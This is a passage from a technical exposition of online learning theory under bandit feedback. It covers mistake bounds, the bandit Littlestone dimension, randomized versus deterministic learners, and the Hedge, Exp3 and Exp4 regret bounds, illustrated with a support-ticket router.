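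For 10 labels, working out steps 4 to 7 exactly gives a bound of about 48L. If L is 10, as it can be for the router, the bound is about 480, far worse than the bound of 65 from eliminating rules. The splitting argument is useful when L is small compared with the logarithm of the number of rules, especially when the number of rules is infinite.

Daniely and Halbertal apply a bound of this kind to a multiclass version of the perceptron, which keeps a list of weights for each label and predicts the label with the highest score. Suppose that no input has length greater than 1, and that some set of weights of total length at most D always gives the correct label a score at least 1 higher than any other. Under full information, this perceptron makes at most 2D² mistakes. With D = 10 and 10 labels, that is 200, and the splitting argument gives an upper bound of about 9,650 under bandit feedback.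 If each input has at least 100 entries, an adversary can force a deterministic learner to make 900 mistakes under bandit feedback, because 100 of the possible inputs can each have any label, whatever the labels of the others.

The splitting method is more a way to prove a bound than a practical algorithm, because one copy can have as many as (k − 1)^L descendants at the last level, or about 3.5 billion for 10 labels and L = 10. Daniely and Halbertal stress that their rates cover all possible algorithms, including those too slow to run in a reasonable time.

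### How close the bound is to the truth

By 2013, the largest factor by which bandit feedback could multiply the optimal mistake bound for k labels was known to lie between k − 1 and a constant times k log k. The gap was substantial, since ln k is about 14 for a million labels. *New bounds on the price of bandit feedback* (Long, 2017; journal version 2020) closed it by showing that the factor grows as k log k. The optimal deterministic mistake bound under bandit feedback is never more than (1 + o(1)) L k ln k, and for some classes it is at least (1 − o(1)) (L − 2) k ln k, where o(1) is a quantity that approaches zero as k grows. When k and L are both large, the largest possible factor is therefore very close to k ln k.

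The upper bound comes from the same splitting argument, with a smaller reduction in weight at each split. The constant multiplying k ln k approaches 1 slowly as the number of labels, k, grows. For 10 labels, k ln k is about 23, while the best choice of weights in this version of the argument gives a bound of about 46L.

The classes that attain the lower bound use arithmetic with remainders. An input is a list of n whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, and each rule has n weights in the same range. The rule multiplies each number by its weight, adds the products, and outputs the remainder after division by p, so there are k = p labels. With p = 7, the rule with weights (3, 5) maps the input (2, 4) to 5, the remainder when 6 + 20 = 26 is divided by 7.

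Under full information, a learner needs to see at most n correct answers to learn such a rule. If a new input is a combination of earlier ones, the learner can combine the earlier answers in the same way and be right. It can err only when the input is not such a combination, which can happen at most n times. The adversary can force all n mistakes, so L = n.

Under bandit feedback, these rules are almost as hard to eliminate as any set of the same size. There are p^n of them, so the elimination bound is p ln(p^n) = n p ln p, which is L k ln k. The adversary can nearly reach this bound because it can always find an input on which the surviving rules spread almost evenly over the p answers. If s rules survive, no answer on that input has more than s/p + 2√s of them. Each "wrong" therefore removes little more than 1/p of the surviving rules, until s falls to around p² and 2√s is no longer small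 compared with s/p. Long's lower bound has L − 2 rather than L because it leaves out this last stage.

*A note on the price of bandit feedback for mistake-bounded online learning* (Geneson, 2021) corrects an error in Long's original proof of the lower bound. To show that the rules spread evenly, the proof picks an input at random and treats the outputs of any two different rules as independent, but they aren't independent if one rule's weights are a multiple of the other's. For example, doubling every weight always doubles the output modulo p. Each rule has at most p − 2 such partners, which is few enough that the argument still works.

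When L is small, bandit feedback may increase the worst-case number of mistakes by less. For L = 1, the worst case under bandit feedback is exactly k − 1 mistakes, as with the constant rules. This follows from the splitting argument, because the first mistake produces at most k − 1 copies, the copy with the correct label never makes another mistake, and each further mistake eliminates at least one of the other k − 2.

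Long left the case L = 2 open, and Geneson and Tang settled its order of growth, which already includes a logarithmic factor. Two levels of splitting can produce (k − 1)² copies, and a mistake is certain to remove only about 1/k of them, so reducing their number to k can take roughly k ln k mistakes. Geneson and Tang's upper bound is k ln k, rounded up, plus 2k. With 10 labels, this is 44 mistakes, while constant rules on two separate types of ticket force 18.

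### The bandit Littlestone dimension

The factor of k ln k is a maximum over classes. *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013) adapts the mistake tree to the weaker feedback to get the exact number of mistakes for a particular class. Each branching point still has an input, but it now has k edges leading down, one for each label the learner might predict. H shatters the tree in the bandit sense if, for every path from top to bottom, some rule in H disagrees with every label along it. The bandit Littlestone dimension, BL(H), is the depth of the deepest complete tree that H shatters in this sense.

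For deterministic learners on realizable sequences, BL(H) is exactly the optimal mistake bound under bandit feedback. To force this many mistakes, the adversary presents the input at the top of the tree, answers "wrong", follows the edge labeled with the learner's prediction, and repeats with the next input. When it reaches the bottom, some rule in H disagrees with all the learner's predictions, so every "wrong" was truthful.

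The learner's half of the argument uses a variant of the Standard Optimal Algorithm, which predicts the label whose rejection would leave the surviving rules with the lowest dimension. Let d be the current dimension. If it stayed at d whichever of the k labels was rejected, then each label's edge could lead to a shattered tree of depth d, and putting x_t at the top would give a shattered tree of depth d + 1. That contradicts the definition of d, so rejecting at least one of the labels must lower the dimension. The algorithm predicts such a label, so each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one.

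For the k constant rules, the same input can appear at every branching point. A path of length k − 1 contains at most k − 1 different labels, so some constant rule predicts none of them. A path of length k can contain every label, which leaves no such rule. The dimension is therefore k − 1, which matches the direct argument. With two labels, the two kinds of feedback are equivalent, so BL(H) = L(H).

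*Partial Feedback Online Learning* (2026) presents both dimensions as cases of a single definition, which marks each edge with the set of labels that the feedback would leave possible. The definition gives the Littlestone dimension when every set contains only one label, and the bandit version when every set contains all the labels but one.

The bandit dimension also determines whether a class is learnable at all. *Multiclass Online Learnability under Bandit Feedback* (Raman, Raman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a learner can drive its average regret per round towards zero exactly when BL(H) is finite. The result covers randomized learners, infinitely many labels, and cases where no rule is perfect. However, the dimension does not give the right number of mistakes for randomized learners.

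### When the number of possible answers is very large

Bandit feedback has its most extreme effect when the set of labels is infinite. Raman and colleagues take a single input and, for each whole number, a rule that always predicts that number. A learner with full information still makes at most one mistake, but under bandit feedback there is no limit to how many numbers it may have to try.

Real systems have finitely many outputs, but the number can be large when an output has several parts. Suppose the company's software fills in five fields for each ticket, with 10 options per field, and staff mark the whole form right or wrong. If the same ticket keeps arriving and any combination of options might be correct, there are 100,000 possible forms, and an adversary can force a deterministic learner to submit 99,999 wrong ones. If staff mark each field separately, the software can try a new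 option in every rejected field at once, so it submits at most nine wrong forms.

Geneson and Tang have a general result for a learner that gives r answers and hears only whether all of them were right. The maximum number of mistakes grows in proportion to k^r ln k for any fixed L above 2r, but only in proportion to k^L when L is at most r. Written text is a more extreme case, because ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10^40 sequences. Daniely and Halbertal's bound also covers tasks in which several outputs count as correct, but a bound proportional to 10^40 is useless.

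These figures are for the hardest classes, and the class a system uses may be much easier. The size of H is one limit on the number of mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least one rule. A learner with 1,024 candidate rules makes at most 1,023 mistakes, even if it has a million possible outputs.

The number of labels that H can assign to the same input also matters more than k. Raman and colleagues call the largest such number C. At each input, a learner can renumber the possible labels from 1 to C and ignore the rest, since a label that no rule assigns to the input cannot be correct on a realizable sequence. The bound then becomes proportional to L C log C. If a company has 10,000 support teams, but every rule picks one of the four teams for the product named in the input, C is 4. C ln C is then about 5.5, whereas k ln k is about 92,000. If C is 2, bandit feedback doesn't add to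 a deterministic learner's mistake bound, just as when k is 2.

Bandit feedback need not cause many extra mistakes, even when C is large. Raman and colleagues give an example, restated here with 10 types of ticket. In one family of rules, each of the first nine types goes to either General or Billing, in any combination, and the tenth goes to General. In another family, the first nine types all go to General and the tenth may go to any of 10 departments. A learner can predict General until its first mistake, which reveals the family. If the mistake was on one of the first nine types, each of the other eight can cause at most one more. If it was on the tenth type, nine departments remain, so the learner can make at most eight more mistakes. The total is at most nine in both cases. An adversary could force nine under full information too, so bandit feedback does not raise the worst case here,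 although C is 10.

Structure can also rule out most combinations of answers. *Sharp bounds on the price of bandit feedback for several models* (Feng, Geneson and colleagues, 2022) studies thresholds such as the refund cutoffs. Suppose a supervisor checks 10 refund decisions at a time and reports only whether all 10 were right. Ten yes-or-no answers can be combined in 1,024 ways, but a cutoff refunds everything on one side and nothing on the other, so at most 11 combinations are possible for any given batch. With the 1,000,001 cutoffs of the earlier price example, a learner that takes a vote among the cutoffs gets fewer than 11 ln 1,000,001 (about 152) batches wrong.

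That saving depends on the software seeing the whole batch before it decides any case. If it must decide each case before the next one arrives, an adversary can choose every new case to split the cutoffs that agree with the decisions so far. A rejected batch then rules out only about one cutoff in 1,024, and the bound rises to about 14,100. Feng and colleagues show that, for large batches and large sets of cutoffs, an adversary can come close to both bounds.

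A learner can sometimes find a shortlist of labels on its own when the inputs are a random sample. In the simple approach, which Daniely, Sabato and colleagues describe, the learner guesses labels uniformly at random and trains only on the examples it guessed right. With k possible labels, about one guess in k is right, so the learner needs roughly k times as many examples as with full information. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (2026) improves on this by working in stages. In each stage, the learner guesses only from a list of labels it learned in the previous stage, so it wastes fewer guesses as the lists get shorter.

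A company can also shorten the list by design, for instance by allowing only rules that choose among a product's four teams. This reduces the extra mistakes caused by bandit feedback only if the right team is always among the four. If some tickets belong elsewhere, every rule in H misroutes them, so the sequence is no longer realizable and the router may keep misdirecting those tickets for as long as they arrive.

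## How randomness and reacting adversaries change the bound

The worst cases in the previous section all need an adversary that knows the learner's next prediction. With the hardest set of 1,024 rules, each rejected prediction removes only about a tenth of the rules on the router's list. A correct prediction would remove about nine-tenths, but the adversary can keep a predictable router from making one until almost no rules are left. If the router draws its prediction at random, the adversary has to decide which department is correct before it knows which one the router will name.

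### Guessing in a random order

A router that tries the departments in a fixed order can make nine mistakes on the class of 10 constant rules. If it shuffles the order first, the right department is equally likely to be in any position, so the expected number of mistakes is (0 + 1 + … + 9)/10 = 4.5. Daniely and Halbertal prove that every learner makes at least (k − 1)/2 mistakes in expectation when the adversary picks the right label uniformly at random from k labels.

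Randomness only halves the bound for this class, but it can do much more for others. In their 2024 paper on bandit feedback, Filmus and colleagues work out how much. Their learner faces an adaptive adversary, and each round has five moves:

1. The adversary presents an input.
2. The learner chooses a probability for each label and reveals these probabilities.
3. The adversary chooses the correct label, or a probability for each label being correct.
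4. The learner draws its prediction.
5. The adversary draws the correct label, if it has not already fixed one, and announces only whether the prediction was right.

The learner's only protection is that it draws its prediction after the adversary has committed to its choice. If the learner puts all its probability on one label, it loses that protection and the game is deterministic again.

### The recurrence

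Let V(n) be the expected number of mistakes still to come when n rules survive. Suppose that the rules split evenly among the k labels and the learner gives each label probability 1/k. With probability 1/k, it names the correct label, and the n/k rules that agreed with it remain. Otherwise it makes a mistake and can discard only the n/k rules that made the same prediction, which leaves n − n/k. Averaging over the two cases gives

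V(n) = (1/k) · V(n/k) + ((k − 1)/k) · [1 + V(n − n/k)].

For the router, V(1,024) is one-tenth of V(102) plus nine-tenths of 1 + V(922), to the nearest whole rule.

The recurrence is easier to solve by tracking ln n, which has to fall from ln 1,024 ≈ 6.93 to zero. A mistake lowers it by 0.105, and 6.93/0.105 gives the earlier deterministic bound of about 65. A correct guess lowers it by 2.30. The average fall per round is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.325, and about 70% of it comes from the one round in ten when the router guesses right. The router makes 0.9 mistakes per round on average, so the expected total is 0.9 × 6.93/0.325, or about 19 mistakes.

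In general, the solution is (k − 1) log_b n, where b = k^k/(k − 1)^(k−1), which is about 25.8 for 10 labels. Filmus and colleagues state the slightly looser bound

V(n) ≤ k log_b n,

which is about 21 for the router. With two labels, b is 4 and the exact solution is half of log2 n, so randomness halves the bound, just as it can under full information.

The bound of 21 holds against both adaptive and oblivious adversaries. However, it applies to the average over the router's random draws, so an unlucky run can exceed it. The deterministic bounds of 65, or 49 after counting whole rules, hold for every run.

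### Why an even split is the worst case

The recurrence assumes that an adversary does best by splitting the rules evenly. This is hard to prove directly, because the learner may spread its probability over k labels and each possible prediction leads to a different remaining game. Filmus and colleagues simplify the problem with von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. In a game where one side's loss is the other's gain and both may randomize, the theorem says that the expected result under best play is the same whichever side announces its probabilities first. The proof can therefore let the adversary go first:

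1. The adversary announces how likely each label is to be correct. At least one label has probability 1/k or more, and the learner predicts it.
2. Let β be the fraction of surviving rules that name this label. If the prediction is right, βn rules remain. If it is wrong, (1 − β)n remain.
3. Suppose first that a mistake would cost the learner more in total than a correct prediction. The adversary then does best to make the label correct with probability exactly 1/k. If V grows like a logarithm, the expected number of later mistakes depends on (1/k) ln β + (1 − 1/k) ln(1 − β), which is largest when β = 1/k. This is the even split.
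4. If a mistake would not cost more, the expected total is at most V(βn), which is no more than V(n).

In the real game the learner moves first, and the theorem guarantees that some choice of probabilities does equally well. In the first round of the earlier router example, 304 rules named Billing, 240 Shipping and 160 Returns. Suppose the other 320 were spread evenly over the remaining seven departments. The router could choose Billing with probability 21%, Shipping with 16%, Returns with 14%, and each of the others with 7%. Then, whichever department is right, the expected mistakes in this round plus the bound on later mistakes total less than 19.2, the starting value of (k − 1) log_b n. Departments with more votes get more probability, but even those with few votes get enough that the adversary cannot push the total above 19.2 by making one of them correct.

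An optimal learner would instead compute the exact value of every game that could follow and then solve a linear optimization problem to find its probabilities. Filmus and colleagues describe such an algorithm but say it is neither natural nor efficient. They leave open whether a simpler method, such as a weighted vote, can achieve the same guarantee up to a constant factor.

No method could reduce the router's worst case very far below 19. In the earlier class of 1,000 rules, three types of ticket can each belong to any department. An oblivious adversary can choose the three departments at random in advance and present each type 10 times. Any learner then makes at least 4.5 mistakes per type on average, or 13.5 in total, compared with a worst case of 27 for a deterministic learner.

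### When the feedback sometimes contradicts the best rule

So far, we have assumed that one rule agrees with all the feedback. In practice, someone may click "wrong department" by accident, or users may falsify a few reports. Suppose the best rule disagrees with the feedback in at most r rounds. A rule disagrees if it named the label the feedback rejected, or a different label from the one the feedback confirmed. The learner can now safely discard a rule only after r + 1 disagreements.

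To bound the mistakes in this case, Filmus and colleagues give each rule a weight of k^(2i), where i is the number of further disagreements it is allowed. All n rules start with weight k^(2r). Each disagreement divides a rule's weight by k², and a rule that disagrees when i = 0 drops to zero. The earlier argument then works with the total weight in place of the number of rules. Contradicted rules keep a little of their weight, which slows the learner down, but using k log_b instead of (k − 1) log_b leaves enough room to cover this. Since the total weight starts at n k^(2r) and b is larger than k,

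expected mistakes ≤ k log_b(n k^(2r)) ≤ k log_k n + 2kr.

If the best of the router's 1,024 rules disagrees with the feedback at most three times, the first of these bounds is about 64 expected mistakes, and each further disagreement adds about 14. A deterministic router that takes a weighted vote has a bound of about 126 in the same case.

Against an adaptive adversary, no learner can achieve a mistake bound of lower order than k(log_k n + r). For deterministic learners, the corresponding order is k(ln(n/k) + r + 1). With many labels, randomness therefore greatly reduces the number of mistakes needed to find the best rule among n candidates, but the number caused by contradictory feedback still grows in proportion to kr.

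The learner does not need to know r in advance. It can start with a guess for r and run the algorithm until every rule has disagreed with the feedback more times than the guess, then double the guess and start again. Filmus and colleagues show that this multiplies the mistake bound by at most 10.

### The price of bandit feedback for a randomized learner

The bound with r disagreements also applies to infinite classes if we split a full-information learner into copies. For a class with Littlestone dimension L, the copies act as k^L rules, one of which disagrees with the feedback at most L times. Setting n = k^L and r = L gives a bound of kL + 2kL = 3kL expected mistakes. A randomized learner with full information must expect at least L/2 mistakes, so bandit feedback increases the optimal expected number of mistakes by a factor of at most 6k.

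For deterministic learners, the largest factor by which bandit feedback can multiply the mistake bound grows as k ln k, and randomness removes the logarithm. With a million labels, the deterministic bound can be close to 14kL when L is large, while the randomized bound is never more than 3kL. The remaining factor of k is unavoidable, because in a class that allows every assignment of labels to inputs, a randomized learner with bandit feedback cannot guarantee fewer than (k − 1)L/2 expected mistakes. Daniely and Halbertal conjectured in 2013 that a bound of order kL holds for every class. Long's lower bound disproves the conjecture for deterministic learners, but Filmus and colleagues prove it for randomized learners when each input has a single correct label.

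With only 10 labels, the logarithm has little effect on the ratio of mistakes under bandit feedback to mistakes under full information. On the hardest set of 1,024 rules, a randomized router's expected number of mistakes is at most about 19 with bandit feedback and at least five with full information, so the ratio is less than 4, compared with 4.9 for a deterministic router. Randomness lowers the bound under both kinds of feedback but changes the ratio much less.

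The improvement also depends on each round having only one correct label. Filmus and colleagues remark that if an adaptive adversary can accept several labels in a round, the problem becomes equivalent to the one a deterministic learner faces with one correct label.

### How expensive predictability can be

For some classes, a deterministic learner makes many times more mistakes than a randomized one. In an example adapted from Filmus and colleagues, a router sends each ticket to a General department or one of nine specialist departments. There are 81 types of ticket, and one specialist department handles all of them except for up to nine types that go to General. The router isn't told which specialist department this is or which types are exceptions.

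Against a deterministic router, the adversary presents each type once and answers "wrong" every time. The router makes 81 predictions, so it names at least one of the nine specialist departments no more than nine times. All the feedback is consistent with a rule that sends every type to that department, except the types for which the router named it, which go to General. Under this rule, all 81 predictions are mistakes. With full information, the router would make at most 10 mistakes.

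A randomized router can choose General with probability 1/2 and each specialist department with probability 1/18, until it finds the right specialist. If it has already confirmed that a type goes to General, it sends that type there. The adversary now has two options for every other ticket:

- It can make General correct. The router then has an even chance of confirming one of the nine exceptions, so it expects at most one mistake per exception, or nine in total.
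- It can make the specialist department correct. The router then has a 1/18 chance of naming it, so it expects at most 17 such mistakes before it succeeds.

Once the router has found the specialist department, it sends all the remaining types there and makes at most nine more mistakes, one for each exception. The expected total is at most 9 + 17 + 9 = 35.

The difference grows with the size of the problem. With k specialist departments, d exceptions and dk types of ticket, the deterministic bound grows in proportion to dk and the randomized one in proportion to d + k. If d and k are both 100, an adversary can force a deterministic learner to make 10,000 mistakes, while the expected number for the randomized learner is below 400.

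This class also shows that the bandit Littlestone dimension, BL(H), does not measure the randomized bound. BL(H) equals the deterministic mistake bound, which for this class is between 10,000 and 10,099 when k and d are both 100. The class of all assignments of 101 departments to 100 types of ticket has a dimension of exactly 10,000. There, a randomized learner has to search for each type's department separately, and the best possible expected number of mistakes is 5,000. The two classes have almost the same dimension, but their randomized bounds differ by a factor of more than 12. Daniely and Halbertal had left open whether the dimension characterizes the mistake bound for randomized learners as it does for deterministic ones. Raman and colleagues showed that it still determines whether a randomized learner can succeed at all.

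When k = d, the randomized bound is roughly the square root of the deterministic one, and the gap cannot be much wider. If some input can have any of the k labels, a randomized learner must make at least (k − 1)/2 mistakes in expectation, and the deterministic bound is never more than a constant times k log k times the randomized one. The largest possible ratio of the deterministic bound to the randomized one is at least on the order of k, but its exact order is unknown.

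### Adversaries that react

Under full information, an adversary gains nothing by reacting to the learner's predictions. The learner receives the correct label whatever it predicts, so its information before each round depends only on the inputs and labels the adversary has chosen, not on its own random draws. The adversary can therefore calculate the learner's probabilities for every round and fix the worst sequence in advance, as it can with a deterministic learner. Filmus and colleagues also require the learner to use fresh randomness in every round, because if it reused a single coin toss throughout the game, its early predictions could reveal the later ones.

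Under bandit feedback, what the learner knows depends on its random choices. Given the same sequence of tickets, a router may find the right department on its first attempt or still be searching after eight. An oblivious adversary must fix one sequence in advance for both outcomes, but an adaptive adversary can choose later tickets after seeing which one occurred.

Filmus and colleagues measure this advantage for constant rules with exceptions, where one of k departments is right for every ticket except in at most r rounds. Against an oblivious adversary, a learner can find this department with a sampling phase, in which it guesses uniformly at random for 16(k + r) rounds and then picks the department with the most correct guesses. It stays with that department, but samples again if it later makes more than r mistakes. With k = r = 1,000, each sampling phase has 32,000 rounds and produces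 about 32 correct guesses, of which about one comes from an exceptional round. The expected number of mistakes is at most 34(k + r), or 68,000.

An adaptive adversary can instead draw the correct department uniformly at random in every round, so any prediction is right with probability 1/k. It stops once the learner has made r/2 correct predictions or the game has lasted kr/2 rounds. When r is large, the learner makes close to (k − 1)r/2 mistakes on average, which is about 490,000 in the same example. The first total grows with k + r, while this one grows with kr, so when r = k the adaptive adversary forces on the order of k times as many mistakes.

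No department is right most of the time in this second game, yet the adversary stays within its limit of r exceptions because the limit for an adaptive adversary counts disagreements with the feedback, not with the labels it drew. When the learner predicts Billing and gets the answer "wrong", that feedback contradicts only the Billing rule. In kr/2 rounds, the learner must have named some department at most r/2 times, so at most r/2 "wrong" answers contradict that department's rule. At most r/2 "right" answers contradict it too, for a total of at most r. The adversary reacts to the learner only in choosing when to stop, so much of its advantage comes from this weaker requirement. An oblivious adversary must fix the labels in advance, and one rule must match all but r of them.

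The example also depends on the same input having different correct labels in different rounds, which no single hypothesis allows. Filmus and colleagues therefore state the result for pattern classes. A pattern class is a set of permitted sequences of labelled inputs, where deleting examples from a permitted sequence always leaves a permitted sequence. Every hypothesis class, or concept class, gives rise to a pattern class containing the sequences that some hypothesis labels correctly, but many pattern classes do not arise this way. For both kinds of class, an adaptive adversary can force at most on the order of k log k times as many mistakes as an oblivious one. Whether a gap of order k can occur for a concept class is an open problem.

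## Exploration and regret when no rule is perfect

The bounds so far require some rule in H to agree with the feedback in all but a fixed number r of rounds. For a real router, r usually keeps growing as tickets arrive. If the best of the 1,024 rules misroutes 5% of tickets, it makes 5,000 mistakes in 100,000 tickets, and the randomized bound k log_b(n k^(2r)) is about 70,900 mistakes. A router that picked departments at random would make about 90,000. A better proof could lower the bound but could not make it finite for an endless stream of tickets. The text of some tickets may not contain enough information to predict the right department, and every learner will keep misrouting those.

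Regret removes this unavoidable part by subtracting the mistakes of the best fixed rule. The goal is regret that grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round falls towards zero. A deterministic learner cannot achieve this on every sequence. With two labels, an adversary can work out each prediction in advance and make all T of them wrong. One of the two constant rules is right at least half the time, so if H contains both, the regret is at least T/2. The learners below therefore randomize. Unless stated otherwise, the bounds are on expected regret against an oblivious adversary, which fixes the sequence in advance.

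### Hedge: every action's result is known

The simplest case has no inputs. Suppose the company has 10 stock replies to a common complaint and sends one to each customer. A reply earns a reward of 1 if it solves the customer's problem and 0 otherwise. No reply works for everybody. For now, suppose that a reviewer determines after each ticket which of the 10 replies would have worked, so the company has full information.

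Halving would discard a reply after its first failure and soon have none left. Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights, only lowers the reply's weight:

1. Give each action i a weight w_i = 1.
2. In each round, choose action i with probability p_i = w_i/W, where W is the sum of the weights.
3. Observe the loss ℓ_i of every action, which is 1 minus its reward, and multiply w_i by e^(−ηℓ_i). The number η sets how fast the weights change.

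Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, credit Hedge to Freund and Schapire, who built on earlier voting methods by Littlestone and Warmuth and by Vovk. The proof of its regret bound tracks the total weight, as the proof for halving tracks the number of rules:

1. One round multiplies W by the sum of p_i e^(−ηℓ_i). By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, this factor is at most e^(−ηm + η²/8), where m is the learner's expected loss in that round.
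2. W starts at k, so after T rounds it is at most k e^(−ηM + η²T/8), where M is the learner's total expected loss.
3. W is also at least the weight of the best action, e^(−ηB), where B is that action's total loss.
4. Taking logarithms gives M − B ≤ (ln k)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the first term large, because the weights take a long time to favour the best action. A large η makes the second term large, because the weights overreact to chance. Setting η = √(8 ln k / T) balances the two and gives

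regret ≤ √(T ln k / 2).

With 10 replies and 100,000 customers, η is about 0.0136, so each failure reduces a reply's weight by about 1.35%. A reply with 100 more failures than another has about a quarter of the other's weight. The regret is at most about 339, or 0.34% of customers. With 10 million customers, the bound is 10 times higher but only 0.034% of customers.

Hedge can also weight rules that depend on the input, with the number of rules replacing k in the bound. With the router's 1,024 rules, Hedge makes at most about 589 more mistakes than the best rule over 100,000 tickets.

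For an infinite H, Ashkezari and Ben-David (2026), in *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces*, start from a construction by Hanneke and colleagues that runs many copies of the Standard Optimal Algorithm. Each copy updates only on its own preselected set of at most L rounds, where L is the Littlestone dimension. On any sequence, at least one copy makes at most L more mistakes than the best hypothesis. There are at most (eT/L)^L copies, so running Hedge over them gives regret of order √(LT ln(eT/L)). Ashkezari and Ben-David remove the logarithm by showing that, if one allows a few more mistakes, a substantial share of the copies does nearly as well as any given hypothesis. The best possible regret under full information is therefore of order √(LT), even with infinitely many labels.

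### Exp3: only the chosen action's result is known

Without the reviewer, the company learns only whether the reply it sent worked. Hedge cannot run, because nine of the ten losses are missing in every round.

Comparing replies by their total successes would favour the one the company sends most. Suppose reply A works for 40% of customers and B for 60%, but the company sends A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Over 1,000 customers, A has about 360 successes and B about 60. Dividing each total by the probability of sending that reply gives 400 and 600, the number of customers each would have helped if everybody had received it.

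This correction is importance weighting. If the learner chooses action i with probability p_i and its reward is x_i, the estimated reward is x_i/p_i when the learner chooses i and 0 when it doesn't. The average of this estimate over the learner's random choice is

p_i · (x_i/p_i) + (1 − p_i) · 0 = x_i.

The estimate is therefore unbiased for every action, including those the learner did not choose, as long as every p_i is above zero. Auer and colleagues combine it with Hedge in an algorithm called Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation":

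1. Give every action a weight of 1, and pick a number γ between 0 and 1.
2. In each round, choose action i with probability p_i = (1 − γ) w_i/W + γ/k.
3. Observe the reward of the chosen action only.
4. Form the estimates x̂_i: reward divided by probability for the chosen action, and 0 for the rest.
5. Multiply each weight by e^(γx̂_i/k), which changes only the weight of the chosen action.

The term γ/k in step 2 adds exploration. In a fraction γ of the rounds, the learner ignores the weights and picks an action uniformly at random. Without this exploration, an action that did badly at first might have so little weight that the learner would hardly ever choose it again and would miss its later successes.

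The regret bound again follows from the total weight. Uniform exploration keeps every p_i at or above γ/k, so the exponent in step 5 never exceeds 1, and for such numbers e^z ≤ 1 + z + (e − 2)z². Summing over the rounds and comparing W with the weight of any single action j gives

learner's reward ≥ (1 − γ) Σ_t x̂_j − (k ln k)/γ − (e − 2)(γ/k) Σ_t Σ_i x̂_i.

Taking averages replaces every estimate with the true reward. If G is the total reward of the best action, the double sum is at most kG, so

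regret ≤ γG + (e − 2)γG + (k ln k)/γ.

Since G is at most T, the best choice of γ gives a ceiling of 2√(e − 1) √(T k ln k). For 10 replies and 100,000 customers, γ is about 0.0116 and the ceiling is about 3,980. Of that, about 1,160 comes from the uniform draws, 830 from noise in the estimates, and 1,990 from the time the weights take to shift.

### How small probabilities inflate the variance

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one round. If a reply always works and the learner sends it with probability p = 0.02, the estimate is 50 in one round out of 50 and 0 in the others. Its average is the correct value of 1, but its variance is 1/p − 1 = 49. At the lowest probability uniform exploration allows in the example, about 0.00116, a single success counts as 864 successes and multiplies the reply's weight by e, about 2.7, while a success for a reply with probability 0.9 raises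 its weight by only 0.13%.

The bound of 3,980 applies to regret averaged over the learner's random choices. Auer and colleagues warn that regret in a single run might be much larger, on the order of T^(3/4) compared with √T for the average. Their modified algorithm, Exp3.P, adds a bonus to each action's estimate, and the bonus grows faster while the action's probability is low. This keeps the regret near √T with high probability, but the constants are large. For the 10 replies, the bound that holds with 95% probability is about 24,400.

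Later work improved the bound on expected regret. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning: A Modern Introduction Using Convex Optimization*, shows that Exp3 can achieve a bound of this kind without uniform exploration if it works with losses instead of rewards. Only the chosen action can then lose weight, so the relative weight of every other action rises when the chosen one incurs a loss. Because the estimated losses can exceed 1, the proof has to bound their squares instead of using the plain Hedge argument, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the resulting bound, √(2kT ln k).

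| Method | Results known in each round | Ceiling on regret | k = 10, T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | All 10 | √(T ln k / 2) | 339 |
| Exp3 with uniform exploration | One | 2√(e − 1) √(T k ln k) | 3,980 |
| Exp3 on losses, without it | One | √(2kT ln k) | 2,146 |
| Exp3.P, with 95% probability | One | Order √(kT ln(kT)) | 24,400 |

The ceiling of 2,146 is 2√k times Hedge's 339, and some growth with k is unavoidable. A learner that splits 100,000 customers evenly among ten replies sends each reply to 10,000 of them, which makes a difference of about one percentage point hard to tell from chance. Missing a reply that is one point better loses 1,000 successes over all the customers, which equals √(kT). Auer and colleagues prove that when T is at least k, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least √(kT)/20 on some set of reward distributions. That bound is only 50 in this example,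 less than Hedge's ceiling, so it is mainly useful for showing how regret grows with k.

A learner can also have low regret and still serve customers poorly, because the best fixed reply may itself be poor. If one reply works for every customer until June and another works for every customer afterwards, each fixed reply fails about half of the year's customers. Auer and colleagues extend their method and measure regret against a sequence of replies that changes a limited number of times. If that number is about S and the company knows it in advance, the regret is of order √(SkT ln(kT)).

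### Rules that depend on the input

The right benchmark for a ticket router is the best rule in H, since no single department suits all tickets. The router could run Exp3 with each of the 1,024 rules as a separate action, but the regret ceiling over 100,000 tickets would be about 69,800. Auer and colleagues' Exp4 uses the feedback better. It chooses a department by a weighted random vote among the rules, estimates each department's reward as Exp3 does, and credits every rule that named the chosen department. With N rules, its regret ceiling is 2√(e − 1) √(kT ln N), or about 6,900 for the router.

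Daniely and Halbertal extend this to infinite classes. They also run copies of the Standard Optimal Algorithm, but each copy has a preselected set of at most L rounds together with a preselected label for each of those rounds. At most (kT)^L copies are needed for one of them to match every prediction of the best hypothesis. Running Exp4 over the copies gives

expected regret ≤ e √(kLT ln(kT)).

For the class that allows every assignment of labels to inputs, they also prove a lower bound of √(kLT)/20 when T is at least kL. The two bounds match except for a constant and a logarithmic factor. Bandit feedback therefore multiplies the worst-case regret by roughly √k when no rule is perfect, whereas it multiplies the number of mistakes on realizable sequences by roughly k.

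This lower bound has a limitation that Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, point out. It requires inputs for which a sizeable share of the k labels may be correct. That suits stock replies, since several may satisfy the same customer, but most tickets have only one right department. For a finite class with one correct label per input, Erez and colleagues show that the optimal regret, ignoring logarithmic factors, is

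min(|H| + √T, √(kT log |H|)).

With 100 rules, 100 departments and a million tickets, the first expression is 1,100 and the second is about 21,500. When the class is this small, the part of the regret that grows with T is about the same as under full information. Once |H| is well above √(kT), the regret again includes the factor of √k, even if the tickets are a random sample.

### Contextual bandits in practice

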